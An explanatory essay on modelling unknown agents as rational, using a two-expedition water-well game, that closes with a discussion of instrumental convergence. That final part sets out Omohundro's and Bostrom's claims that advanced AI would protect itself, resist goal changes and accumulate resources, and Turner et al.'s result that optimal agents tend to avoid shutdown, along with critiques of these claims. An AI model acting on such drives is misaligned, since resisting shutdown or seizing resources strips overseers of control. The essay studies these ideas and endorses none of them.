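# Assuming that other agents are roughly rational when their values and thinking are unknown

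## What does it mean to treat another agent as rational?

In game theory, economics and philosophy, treating another agent as rational means assuming that it picks the actions that best serve its own aims. People dealing with a stranger usually cannot inspect the stranger's mind, but they need some model of what the stranger will do. Assuming rationality narrows the possibilities, because there seem to be far fewer ways to be rational than to fall short of it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and deterrence, made a well-known case for starting from rationality in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical formulation in 1944.

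### Two expeditions at a well

Suppose two expeditions, A and B, reach the same desert well and have no common language. Before seeing what the other does, each must choose whether to share the water or seize the well. Neither knows what the other wants or how it makes decisions.

A *game* is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A formal description lists the players, the actions open to each, and a number for each player at every possible outcome. That number is the player's *payoff*, and the rule that assigns payoffs to outcomes is the player's *utility function*. Payoffs need not be money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes winning and feeling guilt among the consequences a payoff can cover, since all that matters is how the player evaluates the result.

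The table below gives one version of the encounter, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by seizing and 3 by sharing. If B seizes, A gets 1 by seizing and 0 by sharing. Sharing is therefore a *dominated* action for A, meaning that another action does better whatever B chooses. The same holds for B, so two rational expeditions both seize and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shared. This reasoning requires A to regard B's choice as independent of its own. If A believed that B would match whatever A did, A would in effect be choosing between 3 for sharing and 1 for seizing, and sharing could be rational.

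Other numbers make a different problem. The economist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who can approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way. With his payoffs divided by ten, and his labels changed to fit the well, the game looks like this:

| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

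Neither action dominates the other here. A's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff given what it expects B to do. That means sharing if A expects B to share (5 against 4) and seizing if it expects B to seize (2 against 0). When A is unsure, it has to compare the *expected utility* of each action, which is the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. If A thinks B will share with probability p, the expected utility of sharing is 5p and that of seizing is 4p + 2(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.9, sharing is worth 4.5 and seizing 3.8, while at p = 0.5, sharing is worth 2.5 and seizing 3.

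That calculation makes sense only because the payoffs do more than rank the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their order was enough to determine what to do. In an expected utility calculation, the distances between payoffs also matter, and they represent the player's attitude to gambles. An expedition with the payoffs of 5, 4 and 0 in the second table would be indifferent between the 4 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of the 5 (with the 0 otherwise). Dividing every payoff by ten doesn't change those attitudes.

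A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In the first game, the only equilibrium is for both expeditions to seize. The second game has three equilibria: both share, both seize, or each randomizes and shares with probability two thirds. Myerson gives the usual reason for using equilibria to predict behaviour. If every player believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, so they could not all go on believing it. This argument does not determine which equilibrium players will reach when there are several. In the second game, two perfectly rational expeditions can end up with 2 each instead of 5 each because each expects the other to seize and therefore does the same.

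### Values and cognition

The two tables have the same well and the same options, but the expeditions want different things. In the second table, each would rather share the well than have it to itself, perhaps because it hopes to trade. An agent's *values* are what its utility function describes, so if A does not know B's values, A does not know which numbers to put in the table for B. *Cognition* is how B gets from its values and information to an action, including its errors and limits. A could have B's numbers exactly right and still mispredict B because B panicked or miscalculated.

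The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory describes an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, work out which actions are likely to lead to which outcomes, and choose the actions that yield the outcomes it ranks highest, given what the others do. The ranking reflects the player's values, while the other two abilities are part of its cognition.

A single move seldom reveals whether an agent's values or its thinking produced it. Suppose that A offers to share and B seizes. B may have the payoffs in the first table, where seizing was its best option. Or B may have the payoffs in the second table and have been willing to share, but wrongly expected A to seize. In that case, its values and reasoning may both be sound and only its information wrong. Or B may have those same payoffs and have thought it 90 per cent likely that A would share, but seized by mistake,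 losing 0.7 in expected utility. A sees the same move in all three cases. Sharing would have been just as hard to interpret, since B might be generous, confused about a game in which sharing is dominated, or convinced that A would match its choice.

A large branch of game theory allows doubt about other players' values but not about their rationality. In *Bayesian games*, which grew out of work John Harsanyi published in 1967–68, players may be unsure of one another's payoffs and of one another's beliefs about payoffs, but each assumes that the others choose optimally given their information. Epistemic game theory, which took shape in the 1980s, drops that assumption and lets a player believe that an opponent will choose irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory notes that Harsanyi's formalism never required the assumption, which he and his successors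 adopted by convention.

### Means and ends

None of these definitions specifies what an agent should want. The economist Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, traces this view to David Hume, for whom reason is a means of reaching ends that it does not supply. On Hume's account, an act is irrational when it rests on a false belief, such as a mistaken belief that it is the best means to the agent's end, but the end itself can't be criticized in that way.

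Versions of expedition A that all reason faultlessly can still act differently at the well, because they value different things. Suppose the numbers in the first table are barrels of water. A version that cares only about its own barrels seizes. One that cares about the two parties' total shares whatever it expects of B, because sharing gives a total of 6 rather than 4 if B shares, and 4 rather than 2 if B seizes. A spiteful version, which values its own barrels minus B's, seizes to be ahead. Selfishness is thus an extra assumption, and Myerson presents it as one. He says economists find it useful to suppose that people are selfish materialists, because if a theory lets culture reshape preferences, poverty can be "solved" by teaching the poor to love it. The agent need not be human either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists want the theory to apply equally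 to a bear, a bee, a firm or a country.

Some philosophers use "rational" in a more demanding sense. In the Kantian tradition, a rational agent acts on principles that it could will all rational agents to follow. Sugden describes a variant on which both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have a reason to cooperate, since neither would want everyone to follow a rule of defecting. Anyone who expects rational strangers to be decent for this reason is assuming much more than instrumental rationality, and would need a separate argument for it.

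Even the instrumental definition assumes that a utility function can represent an agent's values. Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which economists still cite as the justification for expected utility, derives it from axioms about consistent preferences. One axiom is that the agent can compare any two options. Sugden doubts that reason requires this. He imagines Jane, who must choose between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She cannot say which she prefers, even when the certain sum rises to £10.01, though she prefers £10.01 to £10. If she were indifferent in the two hard comparisons, consistency would require her to be indifferent between £10.01 and £10 as well. Jane has made no mistake of fact or logic; her desires do not determine which option she prefers. Another agent could be like Jane, and then there would be no single rational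 choice given its values.

### How strong is the assumption?

Calling an agent rational can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weakest is that the agent is *roughly rational*, meaning that it pursues its aims well enough that an observer who knew its values and beliefs could usually predict its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar standard, requiring only that what seems best for the agent's purposes should motivate its choices "at least more often than not". If B is roughly rational and has the payoffs in the first table, it will probably seize, but A should not be very surprised if it doesn't.

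A *rational* agent, with no qualifier, always picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its values and beliefs. It never takes a dominated action so long as it regards the other side's choice as independent of its own. But its beliefs may be badly wrong, and it may think that everyone else is a fool. So to know that B is rational is sometimes to know very little about what B will do. A game in which A has the payoffs of the first table and B those of the second brings this out:

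| | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

Knowing that A is rational is enough to predict that A will seize. Predicting B also requires knowing what B expects A to do, because B would share if it expected A to share. If B knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, B expects A to seize and seizes too, getting 2 instead of 0. Larger games can require longer chains of beliefs, in which A's move depends on what A thinks B thinks about A. *Common knowledge of rationality* covers chains of every length. It means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

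An *ultra-rational* agent makes no errors, can calculate without limit, and expects the same of others. In the standard version of this idea, as Sugden describes it, the players have common knowledge of the game, of each other's rationality, and of every logical or mathematical theorem that anyone could prove about the game. Two chess players who met this last condition would know the result of perfect play before the first move.

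Even ultra-rationality can leave several outcomes possible. Common belief in rationality rules out dominated actions, then any action that becomes dominated once those are gone, and so on until no more can be ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In the second table, no actions are ruled out, so A may share because it expects B to share while B seizes because it expects A to seize, and both choices are consistent with the assumption. Sugden, following an argument by the game theorist Ken Binmore, also asks whether the assumption is coherent. To predict B, A must work out what probabilities B assigns to A's actions. Those depend on the probabilities B thinks A assigns to B's actions, and so on without end, so neither player has a place to start.

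### Prediction, protection and interpretation

Observers most often use the assumption to predict what another agent will do. They form a view of the agent's values and beliefs, then work out what it would do if it acted on them well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as something with beliefs and aims in order to predict its behaviour.

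A may instead want to protect itself by making a choice that will turn out tolerably even if B is a very capable opponent, whether or not A believes B is one. The most cautious option is the maximin strategy, the one whose worst possible result is best, which A can choose without predicting what B will do.

After B has acted, the assumption helps A to *interpret* what B did. B seized the well, so A infers that B wanted it more than peace. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson based an account of utility on inferences of this kind. On his account, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable.

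An argument that supports one of these uses may fail for another. Suppose A has good evidence that B will share 95 times in 100 and will panic and seize in the other five. "B will share" is then an excellent prediction. In the second table it is also a sound basis for action, since sharing gives A 4.75 on average and seizing gives 3.9. Now suppose A gets −50 instead of 0 when it shares and B seizes. The prediction is as accurate as before, but sharing now gives A only 2.25 on average, compared with 3.9 for seizing, so A should not rely on B to act sensibly.

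Being able to interpret an agent's behaviour does not mean being able to predict it. Followers of Samuelson accept that "agents maximize their utility" is a tautology on their definitions, and that no observation could refute it. A can therefore fit some utility function to almost any consistent pattern of B's behaviour after the fact, but this does not help A predict B's next move, because the claim would fit whatever B did. Assumptions made out of caution are also a poor guide to interpretation. Before the meeting, A may be wise to plan for the most calculating B it can imagine, but if A goes on to read each of B's blunders as deliberate, it will credit B with aims that B never had.

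## Why assume that an unknown agent is rational?

The usual argument for treating a stranger such as expedition B as rational is that expedition A can reason about how to deal with a rational B, but would hardly know where to begin with an irrational one. Schelling (1960) defended the assumption on these practical grounds in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He was writing about governments that threatened each other with nuclear weapons, and he wanted a theory of when such threats work. He assumed more than rough rationality, since his agents consciously calculate their advantages and have explicit, consistent values. He called this assumption "a productive one" without claiming that governments behave this way, and said that a theory built on it might turn out to be a good approximation or a caricature.

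### The argument step by step

Political scientists and economists have each supplied parts of the argument. Applied to a stranger, it runs as follows.

1. A needs some expectation about B. Schelling defines a game of strategy as one in which each player's best action depends on what the others do. Unless A settles for its maximin strategy, it cannot choose without a view of what B will do.
2. There are many ways to fall short of rationality. Schelling denies that decision-makers lie along one scale from complete rationality to complete irrationality, because "departures from complete rationality may be in many different directions".
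3. If A gives up the assumption, it has to replace it with something, and it has many candidates. Sargent, in *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, makes this point about economists who stop assuming that people optimize in an environment they all understand.
4. If A keeps the assumption, it needs to know less about B's mind. According to *Towards a Not Too Rational Macroeconomics* (1993), economists postulate rationality so that they can predict what a person or organization will do "from the external situation alone".
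5. A can use its own reasoning as a model of B's. Schelling says that analysts who assume rationality can identify their own thinking with that of the participants, and so work out what they would do in the same position.
6. A more detailed picture of B's psychology takes effort, and A should make that effort only if its predictions improve enough to repay it. The political scientist Verba (1961), in *Assumptions of Rationality and Non-Rationality in Models of the International System*, sets this test for theories of how states behave.
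7. Until A learns something specific about how B goes wrong, it should therefore start from a rational B and make corrections later. Schelling recommends treating the results as a "bench mark for further approximation to reality".

Predicting B from the situation alone is hard because the situation does not include B's values. Economists often fill this gap by assuming that a firm wants profit. In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon examines how much political explanations depend on the principle of rationality and how much they depend on added assumptions, such as what the actors want. Verba thinks the rational model fits economic life better than politics because economic calculation comes closer to having a single, measurable goal. He suggests that theorists of international relations used the model mostly for nuclear deterrence because the goals there, such as avoiding destruction, are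 less ambiguous and easier to rank.

Another weakness of using one's own reasoning to model the other side's is that the two sides may be reasoning under different conditions. Verba argues that detached observers' situation allows them to come closer to the rational model than decision-makers do, though he sees no reason to think that observers have better training, skills or information. An analyst who works out at a desk what B should do may therefore assume that B is calmer at the well than B actually is.

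### Counting the ways to be irrational

Schelling names these departures from complete rationality:

- a disorderly and inconsistent set of values;
- faulty calculation;
- an inability to receive messages or to communicate efficiently;
- random or haphazard influences on how an agent reaches a decision, or on how it sends or receives decisions and information;
- collective decisions by people who have different values and whose organization does not enable them to act as one.

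Schelling writes that Hitler, the French Parliament, the radar operators at Pearl Harbor and the American electorate, among others, may suffer from some kind of irrationality, but "by no means the same kinds". We would need different models for a parliament that cannot agree and a radar operator who misreads a signal.

The possibilities multiply quickly, even in a rough count. Suppose each of the five faults can be absent, mild or severe in B. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible versions of B. Only one has no faults, so A has one rational B to consider and 242 irrational ones. This count assumes that the faults never affect one another. If bad communication can make faulty calculation worse, A has to ask the same about all ten pairs of faults, and a B with all five faults then splits into 1,024 versions, depending on which pairs aggravate each other. The count also leaves out what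 B wants. If B's values could resemble those in either of the two payoff tables for the well, A has two rational versions to consider and, leaving interactions aside, 484 irrational ones.

A can't infer from these numbers how probable irrationality is, because the 242 irrational versions of B might have a combined probability of 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The count also depends on how finely A divides the faults. If each fault is either present or absent, the total falls from 243 to 32. Many of these versions will also do the same thing, since B has only two actions available.

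A better reason for starting with the rational prediction is that A may not know how B is likely to err. Suppose A is sure that B has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so that a rational B would seize, but thinks there is only a one in five chance that B is rational. If A has no idea what an irrational B would do, it might treat sharing and seizing as equally likely in that case. The probability that B seizes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so A's best guess is still that B will seize, even though B is probably irrational. But if A learns that agents with B's faults share three times in four, the probability of seizing falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and A's best guess becomes that B will share.

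### When psychology repays the effort

Verba uses much the same distinction to decide when a theory should include psychology. He says individual decision-making can be left out of a model of world politics if it has little effect on what states do, or if its effect varies randomly across the events the theorist wants to explain. In either case, the extra variables would complicate the model without improving it enough. Those variables may be worth adding if a simple model explains events very badly.

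A theorist who models a decision-maker as rational leaves out a great deal about that person. *Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a survey of research on how governments decide, quotes Verba's description of the rational decision-maker, in which personality, preconceptions and other ways of calculating are all "irrelevant to the model".

Random variation matters less when explaining hundreds of events than when dealing with one stranger. A historian of many meetings at wells may find that the panicky expeditions and the overgenerous ones roughly cancel out. But A meets only B, and if B panics, A loses its water. Verba similarly argues that individual quirks have no visible effect among the mass of the public but might have a great effect among the few officials who decide foreign policy. His argument for leaving psychology out is therefore weakest when A has a single counterpart and a lot at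 stake.

### The "wilderness" of bounded rationality

Sargent says that economists who gave up full rationality had entered what Christopher Sims called the "wilderness" of irrational expectations and bounded rationality (decision-making by agents with limited knowledge or ability to calculate). But Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, originally wrote of "the wilderness of 'disequilibrium economics'", which economists enter if they suppose that prices adjust slowly. Some people then cannot buy or sell as much as they want at the going price, so a firm's behaviour depends on shortages as well as prices. Anything that affects how many people want to work may then also affect how many people firms hire, so economists can no longer justify leaving it out of their account of hiring.

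Sargent makes the same complaint about ways of thinking, that the theorist has too many to choose from. Economists who assume equilibrium have already decided that everyone in the model optimizes and shares the same understanding of the environment. Those who drop the shared understanding have to choose what each person believes and how they learn. Sargent finds it ironic that economists "must be smarter" when they make the people in their models less smart, because the models become larger and harder to handle mathematically. In the 1992 lectures on which he based the book, he reported that no general theory of bounded rationality had yet emerged.

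This argument supports A's assumption less than it first appears to. Sargent distinguishes individual rationality from the requirement that people's perceptions of their environment agree, and he interprets the call for bounded rationality as a retreat from that second requirement. A and B have no such agreement to begin with. They share no language, and A does not know what B thinks the game is. Even if A assumes that B is rational, A still has to decide what B believes. Sargent also says that equilibrium theories are most likely to fit situations people have met many times, unlike Eastern Europe after 1989, where people faced new and ill-defined rules. Two expeditions that have never met are more like the people in Eastern Europe.

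Assuming that agents think ahead can also make them harder to study, as Sims shows. Even if the weather in Brazil has no effect on Americans' taste for coffee, it can affect their demand, because Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may stockpile coffee before the price rises. An economist explaining American demand then can't ignore Brazilian weather. In another of Sims's examples, a perfectly rational firm must hire what it needs one period before production. If it has good reason to expect the same demand in every future period, its hiring never changes, so an observer can't learn from its hiring how it would respond to different expectations.

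### Convenient, useful as a benchmark, or true

Someone who assumes that an unknown agent is rational may mean that the assumption is convenient, that it is a useful benchmark, or that it is approximately true. These claims need different support.

Convenience is the easiest reason to establish. In *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, Sargent (2008) says that the hypothesis of rational expectations "makes agents' beliefs disappear as extra components of a theory". Under this hypothesis, people assign the same probabilities to events as the model does, so economists do not have to specify anyone's beliefs separately. He gives two justifications for also equating those probabilities with the ones that generate the data. One is a survival argument from the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. If people can trade claims on every eventuality, and certain other conditions hold, those whose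 beliefs are closest to the truth end up with the wealth and so determine prices. The other is empirical convenience. Sargent says that some economists simply imposed rational expectations where markets were too incomplete for the survival argument to hold. Of the two, only the survival argument gives a reason to believe something about actual agents, and those are the traders who remain in a market. A would need separate evidence that a similar process had shaped B.

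Rationality can serve as a benchmark for measuring how far behaviour departs from it, even if nobody is fully rational. Schelling hoped that understanding "correct" play would help in studying how people actually play. Because his theory's assumption of rationality is explicit, a theorist can relax it one part at a time, for instance by adding a probability that an agent loses control of its own actions. Schelling suggests that a neurotic with conflicting goals might be treated as two rational agents who reach decisions by a somewhat random vote. Verba gives examples of behaviour that is easy to describe as a departure from the rational model. A government may act foolishly because it has poor information, or hastily because an adversary has angered it. Neither is rational, but both are responses to the situation, as the model assumes behaviour to be. Aggression that has its source elsewhere,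 and that a leader brings to every dispute, is harder to fit into the model.

Tractability is a reason to use rationality as a benchmark, since a standard is useless if nobody can calculate it. But A can measure how far B departs from that standard only if A knows what a rational agent with B's values and beliefs would have done. Without that knowledge, A cannot tell whether B's choice at the well was a mistake.

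Some writers on international relations also object to giving rationality this special place. In *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, Mercer rejects the beliefs that emotion and cognitive biases cause only mistakes and that psychological explanations require a rational baseline. He thinks psychology can also explain accurate judgments. If he is right, B might make a sound choice through fear or habit, and A could predict it from B's psychology without first working out what a rational B would do. Mercer wants psychological models to be used alongside rational ones, not to replace them.

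An easier analysis is no evidence that B is roughly rational. B would be the same agent if A had a computer fast enough to handle all 243 versions. In *On the Behavioral and Rational Foundations of Economic Dynamics*, Simon complains that disputes over growth and business cycles rest largely on ad hoc assumptions about how people depart from perfect rationality. He says only painstaking study of how people make decisions can settle them. *Macroeconomics after the Crisis* describes the temptation to skip such work. It calls the dominant style of economic modelling "addictive" because it yields precise, scientific-looking answers, even though those answers have a limited connection with reality.

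Even a simple game-theoretic analysis can easily go wrong. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, recounts that John von Neumann saw the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union as a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, if both sides were rational and cared only about themselves, each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, so the only defensible policy was to attack immediately. Few arguments in game theory are simpler, since this one doesn't require predicting what the other side will do. Yet neither country launched a nuclear attack on the other during four decades of Cold War. Field concludes that the usual assumptions of game theory are a poor guide to conflict, and notes that people in experiments often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

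The failed prediction shows that at least one of von Neumann's assumptions was wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that the two governments were rational. He also assumed that they cared only about themselves, and that attacking gave each of them more whatever the other did. Field mainly criticizes the combination of rationality with selfishness. The governments may have been rational but preferred peace to a successful attack. In that case, their game was closer to the second table for the well, where sharing is the best response to sharing.

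### Using a model that may be wrong

A can have a good reason to assume rationality even if it accepts that the assumption may be false, because a wrong model may be more useful to A than a correct one it can't use. Sims defends large economic models this way, although he thinks their assumptions are mostly false. When a model has many unknown quantities and the data are limited, estimating all of them freely can produce large errors. Fixing some of them by assumption can improve forecasts even if the assumption is false.

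The same thing can happen at the well. Suppose B shares nine times in ten but, under A's rational model, B always shares. The model's probability is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. An observer who instead estimates the probability from how often B shares at a few other wells has an expected squared error of 0.09 divided by the number of observations. After three observations that is 0.03, still three times the false model's error, and it takes nine observations to fall to 0.01. But if B shares only half the time, the model's squared error is 0.25. The observer's expected error matches that after one observation and is lower after two.

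Sims adds qualifications that matter for A. He says that very false assumptions make forecasts worse, and he expects the builders of large models to remove most of them when the models fit the data badly. He also says that if governments have often changed a tax, economists can predict the effect of another change from past experience, without understanding how buyers and sellers each behave. For a tax that has never been tried, they need to estimate supply and demand separately. A stranger is more like the new tax, because A has no record of B's behaviour that would expose a bad assumption. A may learn that its model was wrong only by losing the well.

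Verba says that an explanation is adequate when the "mind comes to rest", which depends partly on how important the problem is. That is a reasonable test for when a scholar should stop looking for causes, but A needs an expectation of B that is good enough to act on. If lives depend on A's decision, A should ask how wrong the rational model could be before relying on it.

In a later chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which Field quotes, Schelling says that theorists cannot derive the principles of successful play "by purely analytical means", at least in games that mix conflict with common interest. They have to study how people actually play. He adds that even rational players might do better than formal theory predicts, and might be right not to follow it. The same book argues that being visibly rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict, so the analyst cannot assume that an agent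 would always want to be rational.

Schelling returned to the subject in April 2005, in a lecture reported in Penn Today's *Let's be rational—or not*. "We can't do without rational choice," he said, but he thought people could make better use of it if they knew where they might go wrong. His examples of irrationality included bad judgment, logical fallacies, phobias, temptation and superstition. He had once shopped for house insurance and found that he could choose to bear the first $250, $500 or $1,000 of any loss. He expected that someone with an expensive house would be interested in bearing the first $10,000 in return for a lower premium, but no insurer offered that. Identical policies also varied in price by up to a factor of two. He concluded that neither the market nor its customers were behaving rationally, though the missing option alone could have had other causes, such as insurers'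 costs or mortgage lenders' demands.

Another of his examples shows a clearer error. He described Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When people ranked statements about her by likelihood, they put "she is a bank teller and a feminist" above "she is a bank teller". That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error doesn't cancel out across people, because they tend to make it in the same direction. Someone who knows about it can therefore predict their answers better than someone who assumes that people reason correctly apart from random slips. But that knowledge comes from questioning people, and A has not had the chance to question B.

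## What does rationality predict when values are unknown?

Expedition A held B's values fixed when it counted 242 irrational versions of B against one rational version. If B might want anything, there is a rational version of B for every possible set of aims, and some of these versions will do very strange things. For example, a rational B would walk up to the well and pour its own water into the sand if it wanted wet sand more than it wanted to live.

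The philosopher Gallow proves a general version of this point in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. For any two of her options that differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires would make her prefer the first, and infinitely many others would make her prefer the second. If the description of each outcome includes what Sia did to bring it about, then for every act, infinitely many sets of desires make it better than all the alternatives.

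Rationality's predictions depend on how the outcomes are described. Suppose Sia can have any outcome she likes for certain, or take a gamble that might produce any of them. If she cares only about which outcome she gets, the gamble can't be better than every certain option, since she could pick her favourite. But if she enjoys not knowing what will happen, the gamble may be best. Gallow thinks real decisions are like this, because an agent can care about how it spends its time as well as the results.

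So rationality by itself rules out no single act, and it may not make some acts more probable than others. Gallow represents ignorance of Sia's desires by treating all outcomes alike. The observer has the same expectation of how well each outcome would satisfy her, thinks each is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short by it, and learns nothing about one outcome from her attitude to another. On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, so if A knew only that B was rational, it could predict whether B will share or seize no better than by tossing a coin. With n options, the probability that Sia chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.

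### What most aims have in common

In practice, A thinks B is more likely to want water than wet sand, because B's people have to drink whether they came to the desert for gold, to visit a shrine or to draw a map. Agents with very different final aims have reason to want many of the same means, which theorists call *instrumental convergence*.

The best-known versions of the idea come from work on AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to protect themselves, prevent changes to their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Later writers have mostly discussed the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. He held that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final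 goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and other writers have added power.

Bostrom's "therefore" leaves a gap between the claim that something would help agents reach their goals and the claim that they will pursue it. Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow makes the same distinction by noting that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail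 anyway. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Instrumental convergence gives A good reason to think that B wants water, but A's decision depends on how B will try to get it. B may want water in both of the payoff tables from the start of the report, yet a rational B seizes the well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and may share it in the other game, because what B would lose by seizing it differs between the two.

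### Counting the aims that favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to turn instrumental convergence into a theorem. To illustrate their argument, suppose B comes to a fork. One road leads to a valley that B can never leave. The other leads to a junction, from which B can go on to either of two oases and stay there for good. B cares only about where it ends up, and the three destinations are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it in some order. The valley is worth most in two of the six possible orders and an oasis is worth most in the other four, so B takes the road to the junction in those four. With nine oases, the valley is one of ten destinations, so B would head for the junction in nine tenths of the possible orders.

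The theorem covers agents that move step by step among a finite number of states and get a reward in each. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted at some rate. Shuffling the rewards of any one reward function among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every such set, at least as many functions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

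The result requires that the larger set of possible futures contain a copy of the smaller one. In the example, swapping the labels of the valley and one oasis turns "stay in the valley" into "stay at that oasis". Whenever the valley is best, swapping its reward with that oasis's makes the oasis best. The valley therefore can't be the best choice under more shuffles of the rewards than the junction is. The result also requires that the agent have no other way to reach either set of futures.

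They define a state's power as the best result the agent could achieve from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. They leave out the reward for already being in that state and rescale the average to keep it finite. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the valley has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. With nine oases, the junction's power would be 0.9.

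Many models represent shutting down an agent as putting it into a single state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown in such models. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorem assumes an optimal agent that can see its whole environment, but most real tasks hide part of the environment, and agents that learn are rarely optimal. The result for average reward shows where an agent tends to end up but not which route it takes, and in one of the paper's examples, seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. The prediction also depends on how far ahead B looks. If B cares only about its next step, and A has no reason to think B values the junction more than the valley, B is equally likely to take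 either road. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents and finite environments of this kind to any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes.

### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad objects that a particular agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. If B values the valley most, it goes to the valley, even though it would have gone the other way under four of the six possible orders. The count matters only if B could easily have had those other values. That may be true of some agents, but the theorem doesn't show it.

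Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller describes the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. At the fork, A could get this result by dividing the valley into a hundred campsites. The best destination would then be in the valley in 100 cases out of 102. A could reasonably object that B would hardly care which campsite it got, but this relies on a view of what B values, which the count was meant to avoid. The number of aims that favour the junction therefore depends on how finely A divides the destinations, just as the number of ways to be irrational depended on how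 finely A divided the faults.

Gallow finds that, under his way of representing ignorance, rational agents with random desires are somewhat more likely than chance to keep their present desires, to choose acts that give them more choices later, and to choose acts that leave less to chance. He does not find a general tendency to seek survival, acquire resources or improve their thinking.

The tendency to leave less to chance comes from the averaging in expected utility. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is that outcome's value, however high or low. For an act with many possible outcomes, it is an average of their values, which is usually less extreme. If the values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the spread of the average is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for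 two equally likely outcomes and 0.5 for four. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow puts the chances of choosing each at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Staying alive might leave more to chance than dying if a surviving Sia would disrupt the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

Gallow's assumption of independence is easy to doubt, because most agents value similar outcomes similarly. Someone who learned that B loved one oasis would expect it to like the oasis next door. Replying to critics of a draft, Gallow accepted that his probability distribution over desires was the place to object, but asked which distribution they would use instead. Even his support for Bostrom on keeping one's desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental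 rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis without assuming independence. He defines a position as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random aims is more likely to choose the first. If the range is wider in every direction, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it. Having more money or energy can come close to widening the range in every direction.

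But few real choices are so one-sided, and having more options doesn't always help. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a gamble that gives three outcomes with chances of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Or it can choose between two other gambles, one with chances of 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. All three gambles give the third outcome the same chance, so the agent takes the single gamble if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the pair if it prefers the second to the first. An agent with random aims is therefore equally likely to do either, even though the pair seems to offer more power.

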